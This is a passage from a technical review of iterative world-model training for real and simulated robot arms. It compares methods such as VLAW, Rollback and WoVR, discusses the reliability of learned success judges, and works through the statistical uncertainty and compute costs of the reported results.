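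Only the newest batch shows what the latest policy does, so giving it so little weight could hide the errors that the deployment revealed. Training more on that batch would offset this but risks overfitting to it. Retraining from scratch avoids the inherited bias but takes more computing time. In a loop with five or ten deployments, that extra time is usually minor compared with another trial on the plant.

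The abrupt policy changes that Ji and colleagues warn about are more likely when the model is retrained from scratch, because a new network may differ from the old one where data is sparse. *Multi-timestep models for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* retrains from scratch every round, while Lambert and colleagues trained their HalfCheetah models incrementally. None of these studies compared the two approaches over a few large batches.

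Engineers whose loop has stalled can make a version of the comparison without another deployment by holding out part of the latest batch, training a fresh network on the rest of the data, and testing both it and the old network on the held-out part. If the fresh network's predictions are clearly better over the planning horizon, the old weights were limiting the model. If both networks predict badly, the targets or the model class are more likely causes. If both predict well, the policy learner may be at fault, the policy may already be near its limit, or the loop may be stuck like the delivery robot that never tries route B.

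## Two rounds on real robots with video world models

Most of the transition models discussed so far learned only from data on the task at hand. Since early 2026, several robotics groups have run the loop on real arms with a VLA policy, which chooses the robot's actions, and a world model, which predicts video of the results, both pretrained on other data. In *World Model for Robot Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) require that the predicted future not only look plausible but also change with the robot's actions in a way that helps the robot decide what to do.

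### How pretraining changes the loop

Each new batch is small compared with the pretraining data. Ctrl-World, the world model in several of these experiments, was trained on about 95,000 trajectories from DROID, a large collection of robot-arm recordings. A round of 250 new rollouts adds about a quarter of one percent. Engineers therefore have to use the new data to correct the model on a few tasks, and they usually mix in some of the old data to avoid overfitting to the new.

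The reward also changes to task success or failure. People can't watch thousands of imagined videos, so a learned judge, often a general vision-language model, labels them. The judge adds a second source of model bias, since it may mislabel a video, while the world model may show a success where the real arm would fail. A better judge can't fix the world model's errors because its only input is the video.

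World models trained on demonstrations tend to predict success too often, because most demonstrations succeed. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robotic world models, a model instructed to show a robot failing to lift a milk carton instead produced a video of a clean lift.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured this over-optimism on a real arm. They adapted Ctrl-World to their scene using only successful demonstrations, then gave it 71 action sequences that had failed on the robot. By an image-similarity measure, 65 of the predicted endings looked more like success than failure. That measure probably overstates the problem, because on a smaller set of 15 failures, 13 predictions were successes by that measure but human raters judged only eight to be successes.

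### VLAW, step by step

In *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a Franka arm performed five types of task: stacking blocks, opening a book, erasing marks from a whiteboard, scooping snacks into a bowl and drawing a circle. These involve contact and deformable objects, which conventional simulators handle badly. The policy was $\pi_{0.5}$, a pretrained VLA, prepared for its first deployment with 25 expert demonstrations per task type. Each of the two rounds then went as follows.

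1. The policy attempts each type of task 50 times on the real arm, and the operators mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. Ctrl-World trains for 50,000 steps on all the real rollouts so far, mixed with DROID data. In the first round only, the judge also trains on the operators' labels.
3. The policy runs 500 times per task type inside the updated world model, starting from images recorded on the real robot.
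4. The judge picks out the imagined successes.
5. The policy trains for 2,000 steps to imitate the real and imagined successes.

The policy can improve by imitating its own successful attempts because its actions vary between attempts. In one case the real arm failed to grasp the scoop, but some imagined attempts from the same starting image succeeded, and the policy could learn from those. Failed rollouts affect the policy only indirectly, by training the world model and, in the first round, the judge.

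To test the world model, Guo and colleagues replayed recorded actions from 50 short clips, 30 of which ended in success and 20 in failure. A version adapted with expert demonstrations alone wrongly predicted success for 11 of the 20 failures. Adding the policy's own rollouts reduced this to one, while the number of successes wrongly predicted as failures rose from two to four. The model had therefore become better at distinguishing success from failure, rather than just predicting failure more often.

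Experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that a policy's own failures may not be the most useful kind to train on. In a simulator, they trained one copy of a different model on 140 fresh policy failures and another on 140 failures made by altering successful demonstrations partway through. The average success scores for successful and failing actions differed by 0.014 in the first copy and 0.124 in the second. However, the test failures were also altered demonstrations, which favours the second copy.

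### What each VLAW round added

The comparison method, filtered imitation, gets the same number of real rollouts but has no world model, so it imitates only real successes. The table shows success rates in percent, with 50 trials per task type.

| Task | Base policy | Filtered imitation, round 1 | Round 2 | VLAW, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 62 | 80 | 88 | 80 | 92 |
| Erasing | 46 | 62 | 76 | 72 | 86 |
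| Opening a book | 56 | 72 | 82 | 80 | 86 |
| Scooping | 44 | 64 | 74 | 72 | 92 |
| Drawing | 22 | 46 | 56 | 68 | 78 |
| Mean | 46.0 | 64.8 | 75.2 | 74.4 | 86.8 |

The first round added 28.4 points and the second added 12.4, for a total of 40.8, although the paper's abstract gives the total as 39.2. With 250 trials per policy, the standard error of the second gain is 3.5 points, so the gain is much larger than the trial noise.

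Imagined data added 11.6 points to the final result, with a standard error of 3.4. They helped most in drawing, where the base policy had succeeded in only 11 of 50 attempts, which left filtered imitation few successes to copy. They made no difference in the first round of stacking, which had 31 real successes.

Most of this advantage came from the first round, after which VLAW led by 9.6 points. In the second round, VLAW gained 12.4 points and filtered imitation gained 10.4 without any world model, a difference of 2.0 with a standard error of 5.3. VLAW had less room to improve, though, and it eliminated about half of its remaining failures, compared with about 30% for filtered imitation. It is unclear from these data whether the world model became more useful after training on the second batch.

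### How far to trust a learned judge

The judge in VLAW is a small version of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. Guo and colleagues first asked it for a plain yes or no on whether each trajectory succeeded, and checked its answers on 40 trajectories by hand. It labeled 23 as successes, close to the true 22, but 15 of its 40 labels were wrong, with eight failures labeled as successes and seven successes labeled as failures.

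Such errors do more harm on hard tasks. If the judge made them at the same rates on drawing, where only 22% of attempts succeeded at first, about 70% of the rollouts it accepted would be failures. Accepting a rollout only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced the number of accepted failures. The stricter threshold also rejects more successful rollouts, but since the rollouts are imagined, this wastes only computing time, which is less harmful than training the policy on failures.

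The count of 23 against 22 also shows the risk of evaluating a judge by its totals. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), a real-robot experiment, the final success rate was 70.4% when scored by a vision-language model and 71.9% when scored by human assessors. This agreement supports the reported progress, but it doesn't show that the individual labels, which the policy learns from, were right.

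A judge can also become less reliable as the policy changes. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tracked a success classifier over five to eight rounds of simulated manipulation. In one round, the classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures as successes because the new policy had learned to hold the object at the edge of the basket, which looks like a successful placement. In another run, the classifier was retrained on a batch without failures and then missed the next policy's failures. Larger off-the-shelf models could not easily replace it, and the largest one tested rejected many real successes. VLAW trains its judge only on the first batch, so a third or fourth round could produce kinds of failures that were not in the judge's training data.

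### A second round from the same starting policy

*World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adds an output to the world model that predicts success from the same internal representation that produces the video. On a real cup-placing task, this output matched the true result 94% of the time, compared with 84% for a separate vision-language model given the same generated video.

Their training data contain many attempts in which the robot narrowly fails. Without these attempts, the share of generated videos with the correct outcome on the real task fell from 90% to 54%. The policy improves by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts instead of by imitation, so failures affect it directly.

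The experiment consisted of two rounds on two real tasks, with 30 trials per policy. Success rose from 13.3% to 36.7% and then 50.0% at placing a cup on a plate, and from 26.7% to 40.0% and then 53.3% at pushing a cube into a dustpan. The second round added 13.3 percentage points on each task, or four more successes in 30 trials. The standard error of the average second-round gain is 9.0 points, so that gain is uncertain, but the total improvement over both rounds is clear.

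The design makes this second gain more informative than VLAW's. In VLAW, the second-round policy continues from the first, so it has had twice as much training. Here, each round starts again from the same base policy, and both world models start from the same pretrained checkpoint, so the first policy's training doesn't carry over to the second. If both policies had the same amount of reinforcement learning, the extra 13.3 points came from the new data used to train the world model.

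Liu and colleagues also saw how this could happen in the cube task, where the first policy sometimes moved the gripper in front of the cube and the first world model wrongly rewarded it. After retraining on a batch that included rollouts from that policy, the model predicted their outcomes better, and the second policy pushed more precisely. Deployment exposed an overestimate and retraining corrected it, as with the delivery robot's route A.

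### A large gain without a second batch

In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA policy by reinforcement learning in a world model, with GPT-4o as the judge. Before they collected any new real data, success rose from 4% to 72% at putting an eggplant in a sink and from 8% to 78% at putting it in a basket. Success at closing a drawer stayed at 62%.

To test repeated updating, they then collected about 100 real trajectories for each of four tasks, retrained the world model on them and trained the policy again. They report the resulting success rate for only one of the tasks, closing the drawer, where it reached 95%.

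Another of their experiments weakens this seemingly strong evidence for the second round. When they trained the policy in the *original* world model, starting from an image of the test scene, it closed the drawer in 100% of trials. This took one image per scene and no new real rollouts, so practising on the test scene could explain the whole gain. Performance on the other tasks generally fell after this training.

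Imitating imagined successes worked much less well here than in VLAW. It raised success on the two eggplant tasks to only 10% and 17%, and slightly lowered success on the drawer tasks. This may be because this version had no new real rollouts to correct the world model, but its policy and judge also differed from VLAW's.

More recent work confirms that a single correction can produce a large gain. In *WEVO*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 20 real rollouts per task to adapt a world model for a humanoid robot. Training in that model raised mean success on three tasks from 23.3% to 75.0%, compared with 48.3% for reinforcement learning on the real robot. Such a large gain in the first round leaves less room for improvement in later rounds.

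### When VLAW's recipe made the policy worse

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, reproduced the VLAW recipe in a simulator with Ctrl-World and a different VLA policy. On a task that involves rotating a QR code, success fell from 59% to 46% after one round and to 14% after two. With 100 trials at each stage, the overall fall is more than seven times its standard error. This shows that repeated rounds can lower success, and that the second can lower it more than the first, but one simulated task with another policy doesn't refute the results on the real arm.

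They traced the problem to the imagined rollouts. Some showed progress only because the arm became distorted or the gripper disappeared. Others looked realistic but didn't follow the policy's actions, so a policy that imitates them learns actions that fail. In one example from another task, emptying a small bin into a larger one, the world model showed the robot lifting and pouring, but the same actions in the simulator left the small bin where it was.

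Their test, WorldEcho, measures how well a world model follows actions. It runs 1,750 action sequences in the simulator and compares the gripper's true path with its path in the generated video. Some sequences come from experts, and others are altered, transferred to a new scene, produced by a learned policy or drawn from the full range of feasible actions. Six models trained only on expert demonstrations all did worse outside those demonstrations. Their error, which includes a fixed penalty for visibly broken videos, rose by 2.2 to 4.8 centimetres.

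WorldSync, the improved world model, trains on this wider range of actions. It also learns to predict the arm's motion from its internal video features. Some of its training uses pairs of rollouts that start from the same image but use different actions, so it has to predict how the action changes the result.

They also added a second filter to the loop. After a judge discards imagined rollouts with too little progress, the new filter discards those in which the visible motion doesn't match the actions. They used this loop to compare WorldSync with a Ctrl-World trained on expert demonstrations. On the simulated bin task, each round used 30 simulator rollouts and 3,000 imagined ones. Success rose from 52% to 54% after one round and 57% after two with Ctrl-World, and to 57% and then 65% with WorldSync.

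The number of usable imagined rollouts fell between the rounds, from 553 to 365 with WorldSync and from 452 to 323 with Ctrl-World. Almost the same number passed the progress filter each time, so the drop occurred at the motion filter. The updated policies may have moved into situations the world models handled worse, but the motion filter's formula allows another explanation. It divides each rollout's rotation error by that round's median, so a uniform rise in error would not change the count. It also favours rollouts in which the gripper closes *further* from where the expert's did, so a policy that became more like the expert could lose rollouts even if the world model got no worse.

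The comparison also doesn't show which part of WorldSync helped. Simply training Ctrl-World on the wider range of actions reduced its WorldEcho error from 3.8 to 2.9 centimetres, which closed more than half the gap to WorldSync's 2.3. Chen and colleagues did not run the policy loop with that version of Ctrl-World.

### What 25 trials can show

They also ran the adapted loop on three real robot platforms, with 25 trials per success rate. For a success rate $p$ over $n$ independent trials, the standard error is

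$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a rate of 50% over 25 trials, the standard error is 10 points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 14 points, so the rates must differ by nearly 30 points to be two standard errors apart. The table applies the formula to the published rates, in percent.

| Task and rounds | Start | Ctrl-World | WorldSync | WorldSync's gain | WorldSync's lead |
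|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup stacking, 2 | 48 | 56 | 68 | 20 ± 13.7 | 12 ± 13.6 |
| Box packing, 1 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 20 ± 13.9 | 20 ± 13.9 |
| Bread placement, 1 | 76 | 84 | 96 | 20 ± 9.4 | 12 ± 8.3 |
| Pen collection, 1 | 72 | 64 | 88 | 16 ± 11.1 | 24 ± 11.6 |
| Mean | 59 | 61 | 78 | 19 ± 6.1 | 17 ± 6.0 |

No single task gives a convincing result. The gain in bread placement and the lead in pen collection are each just over two standard errors, but Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable for such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.10 for both. Ctrl-World's apparent decline in pen collection, from 72% to 64%, is a difference of two trials.

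Averaged across the four tasks, WorldSync improved the starting policy by about three standard errors and beat Ctrl-World by nearly as much. Ctrl-World's own average gain of 2 ± 6.6 points could easily be zero. These results support the claim that a world model that follows actions better produces a better policy. But three of the four tasks had only one round, so they provide little evidence about whether gains accumulate.

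Results on the simulated bin task are uncertain even with 100 trials per policy. WorldSync's total gain of 13 points and its final lead of 8 points each have a standard error of 6.9 points. Every policy faced the same 100 starting conditions, so comparing them case by case might give more precise estimates.

Evaluations with few trials are especially misleading when engineers keep the best result. In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026), an automated system tried to improve a VLA policy on simulated tasks. In round two, a policy scored 63% over 100 trials, and no policy in the following rounds beat that score. The same policy scored 56.5% over 1,200 trials, so the apparent long stall was partly due to a lucky score in round two.

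### What two rounds cannot show

Two rounds give two gains, which is too few to identify a trend. VLAW's failure rate fell from 54% to 25.6% and then 13.2%, so each round roughly halved it. If that continued, a third round would raise success to 93.4%. If the gap to the best achievable rate instead shrank in inverse proportion to the amount of data, as in linear-quadratic control, success would reach about 90.9%. If the loop had stalled, success would stay at 86.8%. With 250 trials per policy, the standard error of the change would be about 2.8 points, so a third round might not distinguish these cases.

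The trial counts also don't show how much results vary between repeated runs of the whole loop, and the published real-robot results don't measure this variation. The loops have no step for rejecting a bad refit. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that VLAW, World-VLA-Loop and World-Gymnast leave open whether to keep or discard a retrained world model.

VLAW also lacks a same-data comparison. By its second round, it had 100 real rollouts per task type, but nobody tested a single round with 100 rollouts from the base policy. There is reason to expect the loop to do better on hard tasks, because it collects more successes. In drawing, the base policy would produce about 22 successes in 100 attempts, while the loop's two batches contained about 45. In stacking, the figures are 62 and 71, so the advantage would probably be smaller.

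A frozen-model comparison would take less work. Engineers could repeat VLAW's second round with the same real rollouts but generate the imagined rollouts with the first round's world model. They would need 250 more robot trials to score the resulting policy, but no new training data from the robot.

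## Real robots with the model frozen or left out

In *Rollback*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a different robot to compare a world model that kept learning from the robot's latest attempts with a frozen one. They trained a VLA policy for eight hours with each. The robot had to toss a ball into a bucket, pull blocks out of a wooden tower without toppling it, and play tabletop curling against a person.

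### Going back to a past decision

After a bad throw, nobody can return a real robot to the exact state it was in before the release. But a computer can easily save a world model's internal state and reload it. Rollback uses this in five steps.

1. **Attempt.** The robot tries the task with the latest policy and either succeeds or fails.
2. **Go back.** A search program picks a moment partway through a recorded attempt and has the policy propose different actions from there.
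3. **Continue.** The world model predicts what follows each action, and a learned judge decides whether the predicted attempt succeeds.
4. **Compare.** An action's score is the share of its continuations that succeed. If one throw succeeds in two of three continuations and another in one of three, the first gets the highest of five labels and the second gets the middle one.
5. **Train.** The policy learns to produce actions that match a given label, and on the robot it always gets the highest label as its input. The world model trains on the real attempts.

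All of this runs at once, and the robot switches to a newer policy between attempts. Rollback is therefore closer to online learning than to a loop with five or ten deployments, but it can still show whether updating the world model matters. In the frozen version, the world model stops learning after its initial training on the task, while the policy keeps learning from new real attempts.

### What updating the world model added

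The table gives success rates in percent, with standard errors calculated from the numbers of test trials. The RECAP column gives results for a policy trained without a transition model, which was the starting point for ball tossing and curling.

| Task and trials | RECAP | Frozen model | Updated model | Benefit of updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball tossing, 90 | 25.56 | 26.67 | 40.00 | 13.3 ± 7.0 |
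| Curling, 135 | 51.11 | 52.59 | 64.44 | 11.9 ± 6.0 |
| Block extraction, 150 | 56.00 | 64.67 | 69.33 | 4.7 ± 5.4 |
| Mean | 44.2 | 48.0 | 57.9 | 10.0 ± 3.5 |

The benefit of updating the world model is at most about two standard errors on any one task, but the average benefit across tasks is nearly three standard errors. With a frozen model, the average gain over the RECAP policy is only 3.8 ± 3.5 points, which could be zero. On ball tossing and curling, almost all of the improvement depended on updating the model. On block extraction, the frozen version achieved about two thirds of the gain, although updating also raised the average number of blocks removed in a row from 1.90 to 2.60.

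These standard errors reflect only chance variation among the test trials. Luo and colleagues report one result for each version and task, so a second eight-hour run could give a different result.

The comparison also can't show whether later updates helped. The frozen model had learned from expert data, which contain few of the mistakes a learning policy makes, so the first update on the robot's own attempts may have supplied most of the benefit. Freezing another copy after two hours would test this.

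### Search without updates

Luo and colleagues also built a version of RISE, an earlier method (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), on the same world model. RISE starts short imagined rollouts from recorded states and uses a learned value model to estimate whether each action brings the task closer to completion. It doesn't go back to the same moment to compare several futures.

On ball tossing, the RISE version's success rate started at 25.56%, fell to 24.44% after two hours and ended at 28.89%. The fall amounts to one toss in 90, so the final results are more informative than the contrast Luo and colleagues draw between this fluctuation and Rollback's steady rise. Across the three tasks, Rollback's final success rate averaged 11.2 ± 3.6 percentage points higher than the RISE version's.

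Luo and colleagues attribute this lead to the search and the labels it produces. However, the frozen version of Rollback used the same search and averaged 48.0%, against 46.7% for RISE. Luo and colleagues don't specify whether the RISE version also had a fixed world model, as in the original method. If it did, search alone added little. If its world model was updated, the updates helped RISE little. Either way, the large gain seems to require both search and updating.

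### A test on familiar attempts

Luo and colleagues tested whether updating improved the predictions by replaying the recorded actions from 64 curling attempts in both world models. The average pixel error was 19.52 for the frozen model and 12.96 for the updated one. The gap widened from 2.0 in the first quarter of an attempt to 9.3 in the last. In one example, the frozen model's prediction moved a stone from the centre of the target to its edge, an error that would change the score.

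Only the updated model had trained on these 64 attempts, though. The test shows that it fits the robot's past attempts better, but the next policy depends on good predictions for attempts that haven't happened yet. Setting aside some of the newest attempts before each update would give a fairer test.

Their check of the judge is also small. They found no false successes in 40 imagined replays, but these replays came from only eight failed attempts at block extraction. A judge that misclassified a quarter of such attempts would still have about a 10% chance of getting all eight right.

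### More data, or data from a better policy?

Updating a world model gives it both more data and newer data. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated these effects on two sets of simulated robot-arm tasks. They trained a world model on 1,500 attempts by the starting policy, improved the policy inside it, and collected 1,000 more attempts with the improved policy. They then updated the world model and continued training the policy. In a second version, all 2,500 attempts came from the starting policy.

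| Attempts used to train the world model | Final success, % |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0 |
| 1,500 by the starting policy | 75.8 |
| 2,500 by the starting policy | 77.5 |
| 1,500 by the starting policy, 1,000 by the improved policy | 82.5 |

The loop did better with the same amount of data. An extra 1,000 attempts added 1.7 points if they came from the old policy and 6.7 if they came from the improved one, so about three quarters of the second batch's benefit came from collecting it with the improved policy. The published rates are consistent with 500 test trials on each set of tasks. If that many were run, the loop's lead of 5.0 points has a standard error of 1.8. As in the other experiments, the second gain was much smaller than the first, which was 25.8 points.

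The training curves suggest a reason for the second gain. Before the update, success in the world model kept rising while success in the simulator lagged behind, but the gap narrowed afterwards.

On real robots, Jiang and colleagues collected only one batch, leaving out the second to save effort. To make the data more varied, they used several versions of the policy, saved at different stages of training. Average success then rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise arm. They didn't test how much the variety contributed.

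A frozen model can evidently be enough for a first gain. In the follow-up *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 120 real attempts for each of six tasks, then trained the policy entirely in imagination. Average success rose from 39.2% to 55.8% over 120 test trials per policy, and the standard error of the gain is 6.4 points. Unlike Rollback's frozen model, this one had been trained on the starting policy's attempts, which may explain why it was more useful.

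The result also depends on where imagined rollouts begin. On a four-stage task that ends with a phone in a closed box, Zhou and colleagues raised success from 30% to 50% with imagined rollouts of the whole task. Starting equally often from recorded states at each of the four stages raised it to 75%. When they started at each stage as often as the policy normally reached it, success fell to 20%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the difference between 75% and 20% is too large to plausibly be noise. Poor results with a frozen model may therefore reflect too little practice on the late stages, which new data alone wouldn't fix.

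### Imagined data alongside real practice

*WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the robot practising and uses the world model to generate extra training data from each attempt. It builds on HIL-SERL, an online method that has no transition model and lets a person step in to correct the robot. WorldSample slightly alters the actions of a real attempt, predicts the resulting video and labels it as a success or failure. Imagined data make up at most 30% of each training batch, and less while the policy is still uncertain. The world model keeps training on new real attempts.

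On five real tasks, WorldSample achieved an average success rate of 82%, compared with 56% for HIL-SERL. It also used fewer training steps on average (23,000 versus 56,000) and less training time (64 versus 83 minutes). On the hardest task, moving a ring from one peg to another, its success rate was 42%, compared with 10% for HIL-SERL.

WorldSample also beat versions of VLAW, which averaged 64%, and WMPO, which trains a policy by reinforcement learning inside a world model and averaged 69%. But Xue and colleagues rebuilt both methods on HIL-SERL's policy network, and their VLAW only imitated 20 demonstrations and 50 generated successes. It had no second round, so its 64% is weak evidence of how well the repeated VLAW loop works.

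The paper doesn't report the number of test trials, and one result suggests that training runs varied a lot. On an insertion task, removing the limit on uncertain policies cut success from 95% to 61%, and removing the method for balancing imagined successes and failures cut it to 76%. Removing both cut it only to 86%, although training took three times as many steps as with the full method.

Xue and colleagues tested their world model on real attempts held out of its training. A model trained only on demonstrations had about 65 times the squared pixel error of one trained on the robot's attempts. This is better evidence that a policy's own attempts improve predictions than Rollback's replay test provides. But they didn't train a policy with the frozen demonstration model, so the effect on success is unknown.

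### Repeated rounds without a transition model

The robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced RECAP in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). The training data include demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by human operators. A value model learns to estimate from the camera images how well an attempt is going. An action gets a good label if the estimate rises after it and a bad label if the estimate falls. The policy then learns from the labelled actions as in Rollback, and the improved policy collects the next batch.

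Physical Intelligence ran two rounds on each of two tasks. In folding T-shirts and shorts, the first round raised success above 90%, and the second mainly made the robot faster. In assembling cardboard boxes, success rose in both rounds, and by the end the robot finished about twice as many boxes per hour. Gains can therefore accumulate on a real robot without a transition model. The folding result also shows that another round can increase speed after the success rate has levelled off.

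RECAP has done worse than methods that use imagined data in comparisons by other groups. Yang and colleagues gave RECAP and RISE the same recorded data. RECAP succeeded in 50% of trials at sorting bricks from a moving belt, 40% at packing a backpack and 60% at closing a box. RISE reached 85%, 85% and 95% on the same tasks without collecting more real data. This is strong evidence for imagined practice after one batch, but RECAP did not get a second batch, which is essential to its loop.

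The comparison in Rollback has a different problem. Luo and colleagues trained their RECAP policy for about eight hours, and its final scores on ball tossing and curling match Rollback's starting scores. If Rollback started from that finished policy, Rollback had eight hours more training than RECAP did.

### When imagined data are worth their cost

With the same amount of real data, training in a world model often helps a great deal. In Zhou and colleagues' simulator tests, the starting policy succeeded in 71.7% of trials, averaged over two tasks. Reinforcement learning directly in the simulator reached 74.0% when limited to the amount of data used for the world model, while training in the world model reached 92.8%. Direct training without the limit reached 96.7%, so training in the world model achieved about 84% of the improvement from unlimited direct training.

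That comparison puts direct training at a disadvantage, because the reinforcement learning method it used needs many attempts. Training in imagination adds less when compared with a method that needs fewer attempts. For example, VLAW finished 11.6 points ahead of a version that only imitated its real successes.

Imagined data also help less when the policy is already good. Jiang and colleagues gave direct reinforcement learning and WoVR 2,500 simulator attempts per set of tasks. Starting from a weak policy, direct training reached 44.6% success and WoVR reached 69.5%. Starting from a strong one, direct training reached 89.7% and WoVR reached 96.0%. WoVR's lead shrank from 24.9 points to 6.3, although it still failed less than half as often.

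These methods require considerable computation. Rollback used 48 high-end graphics processors (GPUs) for one robot, 40 of them for the search. Over eight hours, that is 384 GPU-hours, not counting the initial training. For RISE, adapting the part of the world model that predicts images took eight GPUs about three days per task, or 576 GPU-hours. The value model took about another 192 GPU-hours. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method replaces physical demands with computing demands.

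Whether computing or robot time matters more depends on the system. Suppose a GPU-hour costs \$3 and an hour of robot time, including someone to reset the task, costs \$50. Rollback's 384 GPU-hours then cost as much as 23 hours on the robot. A toss takes at most four seconds. If each attempt took 30 seconds including the reset, those 23 hours would allow about 2,760 more real tosses. Nobody has tested whether RECAP could match Rollback with that much extra practice. If a plant needed a week to collect one batch, the same money would buy less than a day of data at that hourly rate, so imagined practice would be much easier to justify.
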